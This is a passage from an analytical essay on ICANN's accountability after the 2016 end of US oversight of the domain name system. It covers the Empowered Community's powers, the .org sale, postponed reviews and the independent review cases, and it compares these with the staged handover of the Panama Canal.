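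The option to leave is also weaker for names than for numbers and protocols. The address registries and the engineers have organizations independent of ICANN, which can end their agreements with it. The names community works through ICANN's own committees, and ICANN's board decides whether to accept a recommendation to separate. The community therefore needed some power over the board to make its option to leave credible.

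### The Empowered Community

The working group on accountability had 28 members appointed by ICANN's constituent bodies and 172 other participants. It tested its ideas against 37 possible disasters, which it called "stress tests". The Congressional Research Service describes scenarios in which ICANN ran out of money, refused a legitimate change to the root zone or fell under the control of a single interest group. For each scenario, the group asked whether the existing remedies were adequate. It also asked whether its own remedies could create new dangers, such as letting a small faction paralyze ICANN.

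The main result was the Empowered Community, made up of five bodies within ICANN. Three of them develop policy, one each for generic domains such as .com, country domains and internet addresses. The other two are the committee that represents ordinary internet users and the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN. Two technical committees, which advise on security and on the root servers, have no vote.

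NTIA listed seven powers that these bodies could exercise together. No power can be used if more than one of the five objects.

| Power | Bodies that must support it |
|---|---|
| Reject a budget or an operating or strategic plan | Four |
| Reject a board decision on reviews of the IANA naming functions, including separation | Four |
| Recall the whole board | Four |
| Remove an individual director | Three |
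| Approve a change to a Fundamental Bylaw | Three |
| Reject a change to a standard bylaw | Three |
| Start a binding independent review | Three |

ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* (2017) lists nine powers because it adds the right to reject certain changes to the governance of Public Technical Identifiers and the right to inspect ICANN's records and order an investigation. The difference is mostly in how the powers are counted, but the right to inspect records matters for the accountability test because the community can't judge the board's conduct without information.

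ICANN's board can change a Fundamental Bylaw only if three-quarters of the directors vote for the change and the community then approves it. For a standard bylaw, two-thirds of the directors are enough unless the community rejects the change. The Fundamental Bylaws include those on ICANN's mission, the selection of its directors, its accountability mechanisms and its duty to support the IANA functions, according to a draft guide to the bylaws (ICANN, 2025). Without this distinction, the board could have accepted the new arrangements to gain its independence and then removed them by amendment.

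#### Why the community needed a legal identity

ICANN had promised to be accountable before, and its board had then abolished the elected seats. The working group wanted promises that a court could enforce, so it designed the Empowered Community as a nonprofit association under California law, with the legal right to choose ICANN's directors. The law calls a party with this right a designator. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) make the community the sole designator of fifteen of the sixteen directors. The sixteenth is ICANN's president, who has a seat automatically.

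A nominating committee chooses eight directors, the three policy bodies choose two each, and internet users choose one through their own organization. The Empowered Community must appoint the people they name, but it can remove directors for any reason. Before taking office, every director except the president must sign a letter agreeing to this and resigning in advance if the community votes for removal, so a director who loses the vote cannot refuse to leave.

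As an association, the community can also sue. ICANN has agreed never to argue in court that the community lacks legal personality, an argument that might have defeated a claim by a loose collection of committees. But the association may not own property or employ anyone, its address is ICANN's office, and it can act only as the bylaws permit.

Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), ICANN pays all the costs, including the community's lawyers, when the community brings a case to independent review, the arbitration procedure for complaints that ICANN has broken its own rules. A panel of outside experts hears the case, and if the community wins, the board must comply within thirty days. The panel's decisions are binding as far as the law allows. A court can enforce them without reconsidering the facts or the law.

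#### How hard are the powers to use?

Removing a director or rejecting a budget takes several steps, and the time limits are strictest for a budget. An individual may ask one of the five bodies to object to the budget within 21 days of the board's notice. The objection must concern a significant issue that somebody raised during the public comment period, so nobody can hold a complaint back until after the board has decided. If that body agrees, it has seven days to persuade a second one to join it. If it succeeds, ICANN must hold a public forum within 21 days, where directors and staff answer questions and everyone tries to settle the dispute. If they fail, the five bodies have 21 days to vote, so the whole process can take about 70 days.

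This design favors the board. Rejecting a budget or removing the entire board takes four of the five votes, and a body that does not reply in time counts as abstaining, so any two bodies can prevent either by not replying. When a decision needs only three votes, two objections block it but two abstentions do not. The five bodies also have their own internal procedures, and their members are volunteers with other jobs. The corporate governance experts whom NTIA consulted acknowledged that the plan put consensus and dialogue ahead of speed, but thought this suited an organization with ICANN's many constituencies.

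ICANN's board must give particular weight to advice that governments agree on, so governments could have influenced a decision as advisers and then voted to defend it. To prevent this, the working group barred the governments' committee from voting on challenges to board actions based on that advice. In those cases, a power that normally requires four votes requires three. However, for a recall of the whole board, the committee loses its vote only if an independent panel has found that the board broke its rules in following the advice.

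The transition seems to have given governments a larger role, although NTIA concluded that nothing in the plan did so. Before 2016 the governments' committee could only advise ICANN. Now it has one of five votes on whether to remove the board, and the board needs the votes of 60 percent of its members to reject the committee's agreed advice. NTIA's claim that governments could not take control is better supported. The committee cannot use any of the shared powers, such as removing the board, on its own. Government officials may not serve as directors, and advice counts as agreed only if no member formally objects. The United States is a member, so it can still block agreed advice by objecting.

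### Who decided that the conditions were met?

NTIA judged the transition proposal against criteria it had written, and on 9 June 2016 it announced that the proposal met them. No law required it to get a second opinion, although it had gathered several.

The three communities and the coordination group had already certified their own work, and the coordination group supported the final proposal unanimously. NTIA then worked through detailed questions under each criterion, which it had written with an interagency group. The group included fourteen other agencies and White House offices, among them the FBI and the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, and all supported the conclusion. This support was useful evidence on security because the Defense Department had its own domain to protect.

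In 2015, GAO found that NTIA had no formal framework for judging the plan and recommended that it borrow from existing standards for internal controls, such as those that companies use to manage risk. NTIA did so and found that the plan left some questions about Public Technical Identifiers unanswered, including what standards of conduct would apply to its board. NTIA treated these as details to settle later rather than as failures.

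NTIA contracted with the Berkman Center at Harvard for an outside view, according to the Congressional Research Service. NTIA's panel of corporate governance experts found the accountability plan generally consistent with good practice and considered the chance of a takeover of ICANN by governments or business interests "extremely remote".

These findings are fairly convincing about continuity. The plan kept the same staff, procedures and policies, so there was little reason to expect the root zone to stop working on 1 October. They are less convincing about the people who had not taken part. NTIA's main reason for concluding that the names plan met customers' needs was that the customers had written it. That is good evidence that the registries were content, but the billions of people who use domain names without belonging to any ICANN body had no comparable way of approving the plan. It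 was also too early to know whether the Empowered Community would use its powers.

ICANN's board adopted the new bylaws on 27 May, before NTIA gave its approval. On 12 August, ICANN's president, Goran Marby, told NTIA that the remaining work was complete or nearly so. Four days later, when Congress was the main obstacle, NTIA replied that it would let the contract expire unless a significant obstacle arose.

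### The opposition in Congress

Congress had never given NTIA responsibility for the domain name system, but it controlled NTIA's budget. In May 2014 the House voted 229 to 178 to bar the agency from spending money on giving up its role. Congress included this ban in the spending laws for 2015 and 2016 as a rider, a provision attached to a bill that the government needs in order to function.

The 2016 rider included a concession that the ban would not apply in fiscal year 2017, "notwithstanding any other law". Congress often starts a fiscal year with a temporary law that continues the previous year's funding on the same terms, and this clause appears to have been meant to stop such a law from extending the ban automatically. Fiscal year 2016 and the contract both ended on 30 September 2016, so opponents needed Congress to pass a new ban by then. The House Appropriations Committee approved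 one in May, but it had not become law by the deadline.

Many members of Congress wanted to supervise the transition rather than prevent it. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for the DOTCOM Act, which would have required NTIA to certify to Congress that the final plan met NTIA's own criteria and that ICANN had adopted the necessary bylaws. NTIA would then have had to wait thirty legislative days before giving up its role. The Senate never passed the bill. If it had, Congress would have had time to examine the plan, and the handover would have had a clearer democratic mandate.

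#### Senator Cruz's case

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, went further with his Protecting Internet Freedom Act, introduced on 8 June 2016. It would have prohibited NTIA from giving up its authority unless Congress passed a law expressly allowing it. NTIA would also have had to certify that the government owned .gov and .mil, the domains of the US government and its armed forces, and had a contract guaranteeing it exclusive use of them forever. Representative Sean Duffy introduced the same bill in the House.

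The demand about domains had a reasonable argument behind it, because no contract gave the government ownership of .gov or .mil, and it controlled them only because it always had. In June 2016 ICANN promised in a letter not to transfer them to anyone else without NTIA's written approval, but a letter is weaker than a contract, and NTIA was about to lose its other leverage over ICANN. Still, it is hard to see what ICANN could gain by seizing the US military's domain while its own headquarters and assets were in California.

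Critics of the transition mainly feared that repressive foreign states would gain influence over the domain name system and use it for censorship. They also did not want to lose the backstop that NTIA's contract provided. The new bylaws partly address the fear of censorship by forbidding ICANN to regulate the content that internet services carry. A binding review process and a ban on government control of the board make this rule easier to enforce. But the critics were right that a government could no longer step in if these measures failed.

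They were also right that the decision would be irreversible, and this was the best reason to wait. Some people who accepted the transition in principle wanted NTIA to extend the contract, which it could do until 2019, so that ICANN could first show that its new structure worked. Another reason to wait was that the accountability group had left some subjects, including ICANN's legal jurisdiction and how it should respect human rights, to a second stage of work that was not yet finished.

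Supporters replied that the community had spent two years on a plan, trusting the government to keep its word, and that after eighteen years of postponement another extension would have given people good reason to think it wouldn't. They also argued that the United States could not convincingly oppose intergovernmental control of the internet while keeping a unique power over it. A trial period would also have left NTIA in the background, so people with a complaint against ICANN might have taken it to Washington, and the Empowered Community would have had little reason to act.

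#### The property question and the lawsuit

Cruz also argued that the transition was unconstitutional because NTIA was giving away federal property without authority from Congress. He and three other members of Congress asked GAO about this in September 2015. NTIA maintained that there was nothing to transfer. It argued that an agency could contract for services without special permission from Congress, and could stop buying them when it no longer needed them.

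In September 2016, GAO concluded that the root zone was probably not government property, which largely supported NTIA's position. The opinion seriously weakened the claim that Congress had to approve the transition, but it did not settle whether the transition was wise or whether such an important change should have gone to a vote anyway. Congress could still have stopped the transition with a new spending ban.

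When they did not, the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in a federal court in Texas in the last days of September, asking for an emergency order to keep the contract in force. They repeated the property argument and added that, without US oversight, ICANN might interfere with free speech online. The judge refused the order on 30 September, and the contract expired that night.

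## Has ICANN been held to account since 2016?

For more than eight years after the contract expired, no constituency of the Empowered Community tried to overturn a decision of ICANN's board. The community's five member bodies mostly used their powers to agree with the board. In 2017 the board wanted to move complaints about ICANN's decisions to a new committee, which meant changing a Fundamental Bylaw. Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) describes the public meeting where the five bodies discussed the plan, the first meeting of its kind. All five then approved the change.

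The formal uses of the powers, apart from routine appointments of directors, are few:

| Date | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Approve a Fundamental Bylaw change | All five in favor |
| December 2019 | Inspect ICANN's records | ICANN refused |
| 2023 | Approve Fundamental Bylaw changes | Approved |
| June 2025 | Ask for reconsideration of a board decision | No second constituency joined |
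| June 2026 | Reject a standard bylaw change | No second constituency joined |
| July 2026 | Approve Fundamental Bylaw changes | Four in favor, governments abstained |

*The empowered community that is not a member*, from the trade publication BTW Media, reports the July 2026 vote, which concerned the committee that monitors the naming service and the periodic reviews of that service. The approvals are weak evidence of control over the board, because the board had usually consulted the constituencies before asking for their consent. The requests in 2019, 2025 and 2026 are more informative, because each time a constituency wanted something that ICANN did not want to give.

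### The sale of .org

The nonprofit Public Interest Registry has run .org, the domain that many charities use, since 2003. In November 2019 its parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a recently founded private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices a few months earlier, so a commercial owner could charge more. Nonprofits, domain name traders and many others objected, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped lead the campaign against the sale. Opponents also feared that a for-profit owner would be quicker to suspend a charity's website when a government or a company complained.

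The Empowered Community could not block the sale, but ICANN could, because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. On 31 December 2019 the constituency for internet addresses, which normally takes no part in decisions about domain names, asked to inspect ICANN's records on how it would decide, saying it wanted to find out whether it might need to use its community powers. Nobody had publicly used this right of inspection before.

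ICANN refused. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*, ICANN's general counsel, John Jeffrey, replied that the right covered only ICANN's accounts and board minutes, and that these contained nothing about the sale. He invited the constituency to file a narrower request. Domain Incite points out that ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy, which anybody can use, is in many ways more generous than the special right given to the constituency, one of ICANN's formal overseers.

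California's attorney general had more influence. ICANN is a California nonprofit, and the attorney general supervises the state's charitable organizations and can take them to court. In January 2020 Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked ICANN for documents about the sale. On 15 April he wrote again and urged ICANN to reject it. He objected that little was known about Ethos Capital and its plans, and that the registry would carry a large debt. He said his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and the nonprofit community.

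ICANN's board refused its consent on 30 April. It objected that the registry would change from a nonprofit with a public mission into a business that had to serve its investors. The registry would also owe $360 million, which it would have to repay from .org users' fees. Ethos had offered to limit price increases for some years and to set up a council to protect users, but the board did not think these promises were enough. The registry remained with the Internet Society.

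Opponents of the sale got the result they wanted, though the new powers had little to do with it. It is hard to say how much the attorney general's letter mattered, because the board already faced intense public criticism and gave sensible reasons for its decision. But the letter came only fifteen days before the decision, and the attorney general was one of the few people who could have penalized ICANN. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the pressure was legal and reputational. Both kinds existed before 2016 and did not depend on the Empowered Community. A charity in Kenya that uses a .org address had no attorney general to write to, so it had to hope that California shared its concerns.

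### A review that did not happen

The first attempt to overturn a board decision concerned reviews of ICANN itself. Under the Affirmation of Commitments of 2009, teams from the community periodically examined whether ICANN's decisions were open to scrutiny and served the public. The transition's designers wrote these reviews into the bylaws in 2016, which require one every five years. The third began in December 2018 and reported in 2020, so the fourth was due to start by the end of 2023.

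In April 2024 ICANN's board postponed the review for up to twelve months, according to CircleID's *ICANN is Broken*, an opinion piece that accuses the board of violating the bylaws. In May 2025 the board extended the delay without setting an end date. ICANN's chief executive would first lead an examination of the whole review system.

The board had no power to suspend a bylaw just because it was inconvenient, and this bylaw existed so that ICANN could not choose when to be examined. There was still a case for the delay. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, wrote that perhaps the biggest complaint about ICANN in recent years was that it took too long to do anything. Reviews take up a lot of its volunteers' time, and ICANN had still not carried out all the recommendations from the third review.

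The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents ordinary internet users, petitioned for reconsideration on 19 June 2025, accusing the board of usurping the community's role. To go ahead, the request would eventually have needed the support of three of the five constituencies, with no more than one against. According to BTW Media, one additional supporter would have been enough at an earlier stage to bring about a public forum. No other constituency supported the petition by the 10 July deadline, so it met neither threshold.

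Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* reported how the others responded. The constituency for country domains objected because, although it agreed that the system of reviews was in trouble, it thought that another review would make things worse and that ICANN should first reconsider how many reviews it needed and why. The constituency for generic domains postponed its vote on a motion not to support the petition until August, which would be too late to affect the outcome. The governments and the address registries do not seem to have taken a public position. Domain Incite left readers to decide whether ICANN was grabbing power or sensibly escaping "endless navel-gazing".

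#### The second petition

In May 2026 the board tried to give its position a proper legal basis by approving a new bylaw that suspended reviews of accountability, security, and the directories that record who owns each domain name. The suspension would last up to 24 months, followed by a 90-day grace period. The board had consulted the public between February and April, and the constituencies had 21 days to start a challenge.

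The users' committee filed its challenge on the last day, 1 June. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculates that the next accountability review might not produce recommendations until September 2029, more than nine years after the previous one. The gap between reviews of the directories would be well over a decade. The committee objected that the board was changing its obligations after failing to meet them, and that the amendment did not guarantee a new system of reviews at the end. It also complained that ICANN was paying more attention to its next sale of top-level domains, which would bring in a lot of money.

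The committee then asked the other constituencies for help. ALAC (2026) argued that it might be better for ICANN to remain in breach of its bylaws than to amend them to end the breach. The argument makes sense because people can still challenge an organization that is breaking a rule, whereas an amendment removes the rule.

The procedure required one other constituency to join within seven days of the end of the petition period. Wheeler (2026), the ICANN staff member who handled the notices, recorded in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* that none had done so by the 8 June deadline. He also recorded that nobody had challenged the three budgets and plans the board approved at the same time. The next day the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) formally ended the process.

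Two constituencies explained their decisions. The address registries asked their members in each region whether to support the petition and declined because no one replied in favor, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). The council for country domains also declined, after holding a special meeting and considering comments from the managers of those domains, BTW Media reports. The other two constituencies sent no support.

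### Do the powers deter, or are they unusable?

Supporters of the 2016 reforms can argue that the community's powers work without being used, because a board that knows the community can dismiss it has a reason to consult early and drop proposals the community would strongly oppose. On this view, having few conflicts is a good sign. Before the transition, NTIA said it hoped the community would rarely, if ever, need its powers.

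Critics can argue that the list is short because high thresholds and short deadlines make the powers too hard to use.

Deterrence is hard to test because, if the board had abandoned a plan for fear of a petition, there might be no public trace. But the delayed review is a fair test of the stronger claim that the powers keep the board within its bylaws. The board failed that test by postponing a compulsory review in 2024 and again a year later. The failure of the 2025 petition must have reassured it.

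The powers may still have had a smaller effect. The board could have kept postponing reviews by resolution, but in 2026 it proposed an amendment, asked for public comments and gave the constituencies a chance to reject it. It did this within a year of being accused of ignoring its own rules, though there is no direct evidence that the petition persuaded it. The board might also be more cautious about a serious abuse, such as diverting ICANN's money. No board has attempted one, and we can't tell whether the powers are the reason.

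The claim that the thresholds are too high does not fit the petitions very well either. Both failed long before the final stage, where the support of three or four constituencies is needed, so lowering that threshold would not have changed either outcome. The 2026 petition needed the support of only one more constituency to reach a public forum, and the users' committee could not find one.

The deadlines were probably a bigger obstacle, but they were not decisive. Potential allies had only seven days to decide, because the users' committee filed its petition on the last possible day. The support period ends seven days after the petition period closes, so an earlier petition would have given them longer. Even so, the country domains and the address registries both consulted their members in time, and after hearing the argument they decided not to join.

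So the most likely explanation is that the constituencies did not agree. The board's critics needed support from people who had less to lose from the delay. Companies that run domains can negotiate their contracts with ICANN, governments can pass laws, and address registries can, in principle, take their work elsewhere. Ordinary users depend most on ICANN's internal procedures, which let their committee make a complaint but not take it further alone. This restriction helps protect ICANN from capture by one faction, but it also makes it hard for a weak group to get a hearing, even when its complaint is about a plain breach of the rules.

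The country domains' position deserves a little more sympathy than the users' committee, ALAC, gave it. ALAC wrote that the other constituencies had dismissed its first petition "without explanation", but the country domains had published their reasons. They disagreed with ALAC about the remedy. An independent examination of the review system, with a fixed deadline, might have satisfied both sides, but under the procedure the country domains could only support the petition or let it fail.

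BTW Media suggests that after a petition, ICANN could hold a non-binding public hearing and every constituency could give its reasons in writing. This reform would not make it easier to overturn the board. Both petitions ended without such a hearing, so the board never had to answer the users' committee in public.

### The Independent Review Process

A company or person can ask for independent review without the support of three constituencies if an ICANN action or failure to act has "materially and adversely affected" them (ICANN, 2023). The panel decides only whether ICANN broke its own rules, but most claimants want to know what ICANN must now do for them.

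#### The fight over .web

The longest test of the process was about .web, which people in the industry considered a possible rival to .com. Seven companies applied to run it in 2012, including Nu Dot Co and Afilias, an established registry company. Nu Dot Co won an auction in July 2016. It then emerged that Nu Dot Co had been bidding on behalf of Verisign, which runs .com and had not applied for .web itself. Afilias asked for an independent review.

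The panel decided in May 2021, and both sides claimed victory. Altanovo, which had taken over the claim from Afilias, reported in *Afilias Prevails in .WEB Arbitration* that ICANN's staff and board had broken the bylaws by treating Afilias unfairly and by failing to disclose Verisign's secret deal. The *Verisign statement on .web IRP decision* stressed that the panel had refused to cancel the auction or give .web to Afilias. Both descriptions are correct, because the panel found a breach but left ICANN to decide what to do about the domain.

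ICANN's board took nearly two years to decide that Nu Dot Co had not broken the rules, and then told the staff to proceed with the company's application. According to Verisign, which welcomed the decision, no director objected. Altanovo started a second case, and Murphy (2023), in *web hit by second ICANN complaint*, predicted that it could delay .web by years, which it did. In July 2026 Altanovo withdrew, and on 22 July Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root zone with Verisign as its operator. The terms on which the dispute ended are confidential. Domain Incite suspects that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw, but nobody has confirmed this.

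The case lasted about eight years and produced a binding finding that ICANN had broken its own rules. But the board that had broken them then chose the remedy, and no panel ruled on whether it had chosen properly. If Domain Incite is right, the process helped Altanovo mainly by delaying a competitor. The settlement did not address the public's interest in knowing whether ICANN had corrected its mistake.

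#### A claimant's criticism

Sophia Bekele has argued for years that people can win in ICANN's independent review process and still get nothing. She has a stake in the matter because her company, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run .africa and won an independent review in 2015, but ICANN gave the domain to a competitor. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID, she counts more than a dozen cases since ICANN invited applications for new domains in 2012, and describes five.

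| Dispute | Outcome of the review | What the claimant obtained |
|---|---|---|
| .africa | The board broke its bylaws | Not the domain; a court later blocked the company's lawsuit |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | The applicant won | $235,000 in fees, but not the domains |
| .amazon | Amazon won | The domain, after a long dispute with South American governments |
| .persiangulf | The panel dismissed the case in January 2026 | Nothing; the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018 |
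| Namecheap | The company won on transparency | ICANN left the disputed contracts unchanged |

The lawsuit over .africa failed because of judicial estoppel, a rule that can stop a party from contradicting in court what it successfully argued earlier. By Bekele's account, her lawyers had told the review panel that the company had no other forum, and ICANN used this against the company when it went to court. She adds in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* that Afilias went back to independent review instead of going to court, and did not get its domain either.

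Her list is selective, and it mixes cases heard under two sets of rules. The panels in the .africa and .inc cases worked under the old rules, which limited reviews to the conduct of the board. The 2016 bylaws extended reviews to the conduct of the staff. The .web and Namecheap cases, which began under the new rules, are therefore better evidence about ICANN since the transition. The Amazon case also weakens her claim that winners gain nothing, though she says that politics settled that dispute, which is at least partly true.

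She also sets a very demanding standard. Proof that ICANN treated an applicant unfairly doesn't show that the applicant deserved the domain, since others wanted it too. Courts reviewing government agencies face the same problem, and they often cancel a decision and send it back to the agency. Arbitrators who awarded top-level domains themselves would be taking over ICANN's job.

But the record is poor even by a less demanding standard. After the .web ruling, ICANN's board could decide again with little outside supervision, unless the claimant could afford a second case. Bekele says a review costs millions of dollars in legal fees, and Verisign, her opponents' ally on this point, gives a similar figure for the .web case. Most people who use domain names could not afford that. The claimants on her list were nearly all companies competing for a domain or selling domain names. The Empowered Community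 would not have to pay, but it has never brought a case.

### Is ICANN independent of the companies it deals with?

ICANN's income comes mainly from the companies that sell and manage domain names, so people often accuse it of serving those companies' interests. Antoine (2026), in *Who's behind the wheel?*, compared ICANN with eleven other bodies that make rules for the internet, including the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium. She studied what gives them "informal autonomy", meaning the ability to run their daily business without direct control by corporations.

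She scored each body from 0 to 1 on two indicators: the share of its governing board who also worked for a company or business association, and the size of its staff, on the theory that a body with its own experts depends less on industry's. ICANN had the highest score, 0.9, and the average was 0.28. The Open Mobile Alliance, which sets standards for mobile phones, had the lowest, zero.

Antoine then looked for combinations of conditions that went with high scores. She used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small samples that rates how far each case belongs to a category, such as "old" or "heavily covered by the media", instead of giving a yes or no. Her four conditions were formal rules that protect independence, the technical complexity of the work, media attention and age. Her media data covered 2006 to 2020, and in 2021 she interviewed eleven officials from six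 of the bodies.

No single condition was necessary for high autonomy, and formal rules alone were never enough. Four combinations of conditions led to it. ICANN's combined strong formal rules and heavy media coverage with being relatively young and doing less complex work than the other bodies. Antoine interprets this to mean that the rules provide a structure and publicity pressures the organization to follow it. One interviewee said that ICANN after 2016 was accountable "to structures within itself", which had to replace the government's oversight.

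These results count against the cruder claim that companies run ICANN. Its directors are less likely to hold corporate jobs than those of similar bodies, and it has a large staff of its own. But ICANN is the only one of the twelve bodies with its combination of features, so the explanation rests on a single case. Antoine's measure of complexity is also rough, since it counts technical words in each body's mission statement.

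The bigger problem is that Antoine, as she says, did not examine the content of any decision, so a body could score well and still favor industry. A large staff may make ICANN independent of its users as well as of companies. Antoine's index of formal rules gives full marks to a body that funds itself by charging for its services, because it does not rely on members' dues. But in 2026 the users' committee complained that the prospect of fees from new domains was distracting ICANN from reviews of its own conduct.

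## How was the Panama Canal handed over in stages?

Under the *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977*, the United States' right to run the canal ended at noon, Panama time, on 31 December 1999. In the twenty years before then, it had to prepare Panamanians to take over. The United States had no option to postpone the handover, whereas the Commerce Department could postpone its departure from ICANN whenever it judged that ICANN was not ready.

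### Why the 1903 arrangement broke down

Panama separated from Colombia on 3 November 1903 with American support. Fifteen days later Philippe Bunau-Varilla, a French engineer who had invested in an earlier, failed canal project, signed a canal treaty on Panama's behalf, before the Panamanian delegates had reached Washington. The treaty gave the United States the right to act in perpetuity as if it were sovereign over a strip of land extending five miles on either side of the canal. Panama received a lump sum and an annual payment.

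Maurer and Yu (2011), in *The Big Ditch*, an economic history of the canal, estimate that the United States used coercion to extract as much as 1.6 times Panama's annual GDP in these negotiations. They also find that most of the early savings in transport costs went to the United States, largely through trade between its two coasts. Panama benefited from the American campaign against disease during construction, which they estimate cut mortality by about a quarter. But the canal's business largely bypassed the Panamanian economy, because the Canal Zone had its own shops, courts and police.

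In January 1964 a dispute over flying Panama's flag in the Zone set off riots in which more than twenty people died, and Panama broke off diplomatic relations. President Johnson agreed that December to negotiate a new treaty. According to Maurer and Yu, the canal's savings fell in the postwar period, so its value to the United States was declining while the political problems of keeping it grew. The negotiations lasted until 1977, partly because so many Americans thought of the canal as theirs.

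### An end date, an interim operator and a schedule

The 1977 treaty replaced the 1903 convention and recognized Panama as "territorial sovereign" over the Zone. From then on, the United States held only the rights that Panama granted it until the treaty expired. If the two governments did nothing further, the United States would now lose the canal after 1999, and it could keep it only with Panama's agreement.

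The treaty's main steps, counted from its entry into force, were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1979 | Panama regains jurisdiction over the Zone and receives the railroad and the land that the canal does not need |
| End of March 1982 | American police and courts finish their work in the former Zone |
| By October 1984 | At least 20 percent fewer Americans from the old canal company remain on the staff |
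| 1 January 1990 | A Panamanian becomes administrator and an American becomes deputy |
| Noon, 31 December 1999 | Panama receives the canal, its equipment and the remaining property |

In the meantime, a new US government agency, the Panama Canal Commission, ran the canal. It replaced the Zone's government and the company that had operated the canal, but it kept the company's power to manage traffic and set tolls.

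The treaty required the United States to deliver the canal in working order and free of debt, because a departing operator may be tempted to neglect maintenance or leave unpaid bills. To keep either country from bypassing the other, the treaty barred both from building another canal in Panama except on agreed terms, and the United States promised not to negotiate with any other country for one elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. The United States could add a third lane of locks to the existing canal, but it never did.

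The treaty's weak point was enforcement. If the two governments disagreed about its meaning, they had to consult each other, and they could go to arbitration only if both agreed. The treaty gave Panama no way to take the United States to court for missing the handover deadline, so Panama depended on American willingness to keep an unpopular promise.

### A narrow vote and a late law

More than two-thirds of Panamanian voters approved the agreement, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Greatest Maritime Infrastructure Project Ever Still Benefits US*. They voted under the military government of Omar Torrijos, who had negotiated the agreement, so the result is weaker evidence of consent than it appears. In April 1978 the US Senate approved the treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than the required two-thirds. It had already approved the companion Neutrality Treaty, which has no end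 date, by the same margin.

The governments exchanged their ratifications on 16 June 1978, as documented in *The Panama Canal Treaties of 1977*. The treaty would have taken effect six months later, but the Senate had insisted on a longer delay so that Congress could write a law to carry it out. President Carter signed that law, the *Panama Canal Act of 1979*, on 27 September, four days before the treaty came into force.

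The act gave the United States tight control of the Commission. The US president appointed all nine directors, including the four Panama proposed. According to SNAC's *United States. Panama Canal Commission. Board of Directors*, an entry in an archival catalogue, the board could do business only if a majority of directors attended and most of those present were Americans. The Panamanians therefore could not win a vote when some of the Americans were absent, and the Americans could prevent a meeting by staying away.

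Congress also used the canal's accounts to protect American interests. The treaty promised Panama up to $10 million a year from any surplus, but the act listed costs that the Commission had to pay first. In his signing statement, Carter (1979) wrote that he understood these to be the ordinary costs of running the canal, which the treaty already put ahead of the payment. His reading was consistent with the treaty, but the Commission would decide, under American law, how much surplus there was to share.

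GAO's *Examination Of Fiscal Year 1979 Financial Statements Of The Panama Canal Organization* lists several new duties for GAO itself. GAO had to certify the Commission's revenue estimates before Congress saw the budget, approve the Commission's accounting system, report what the treaty was costing the United States, and audit one of the payments to Panama. These checks gave oversight to the US government. Panama had seats on the board, an advisory committee with equal numbers from each country, and a fixed date for the handover.

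### Twenty years of joint management

The board's five-to-four ratio was fixed for the life of the treaty, while the posts of administrator and deputy changed nationality halfway through, according to Country Studies, a series of handbooks written for the US government. Panama therefore had the same share of power on the board in 1999 as in 1979, but more Panamanians knew how to run the canal.

The treaty required the Commission to prefer qualified Panamanian applicants, train more Panamanians, and in general recruit abroad only for skills it could not find in Panama. The Commission also had to rotate newly hired foreigners out, normally within five years, so that they would not block promotions. To make this acceptable to the Americans already working there, the United States promised them early retirement on better terms and, where possible, other government jobs.

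GAO reported in 1980 that the Commission had introduced the hiring preference and made substantial progress on the personnel rules, an area GAO called difficult and critical. Panamanians held roughly seven in ten of the canal's jobs when the treaty began and more than nine in ten when it ended. These shares understate the change, since most Panamanian employees in 1979 did less skilled work and Americans held most of the senior and technical posts.

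Dagoberto Del Vasto told Air & Space Magazine's *Panama Rises* that he started as a janitor, when most lockmasters were American. He went through an apprentice school, and after 22 years at the canal he was the lockmaster at Miraflores, who tells pilots when the locks are ready for their ships. One career isn't proof of a policy, but it shows why the treaty allowed two decades. It takes many years to rise from apprentice to lockmaster, and a short transition would have left Panama dependent on hired foreigners.

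#### Land, services and money

The Commission gave up many of the old Zone's activities on the first day. The treaty required it to stop running the food stores, restaurants, movie theaters and bowling alleys. GAO found that the transfer of the Balboa theater, restaurant and bowling alley to private operators in Panama had gone satisfactorily. Panama also took over policing, fire protection, street cleaning and garbage collection in the canal's working and housing areas, and the Commission paid it $10 million a year for these services.

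Military land took longer to hand over. The United States had the main responsibility for defending the canal until the end of 1999, so it kept its bases and gave them up in stages. GAO's *DOD's Drawdown for the U.S. Military in Panama* (1995) examined whether Panama was ready to receive the properties and whether some American forces might stay beyond 1999. The two governments did not agree on a continued presence, and the troops left. A dispute over whether the United States would clean up its firing ranges continued after the handover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Panama-U.S. Relations*.

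Besides the money for services and the uncertain share of any surplus, Panama received a fixed $10 million a year and 30 cents for every ton of shipping that paid tolls, with the rate adjusted for inflation. At the original rate, 200 million tons of traffic brought in $60 million. Panama therefore had an income from the canal long before it took control. Because the per-ton payment depended on traffic rather than profit, Panama had little to gain during those years if the Commission cut its costs.

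### How the schedule survived an invasion

By the late 1980s General Manuel Noriega controlled Panama's government. The United States had indicted him for drug trafficking and was withholding canal payments owed to his government. The treaty required a Panamanian administrator from 1 January 1990 and let Panama propose one. President George H. W. Bush refused to accept a nominee from Noriega's regime and said that the Panamanian deputy administrator, Fernando Manfredo, would act as administrator instead.

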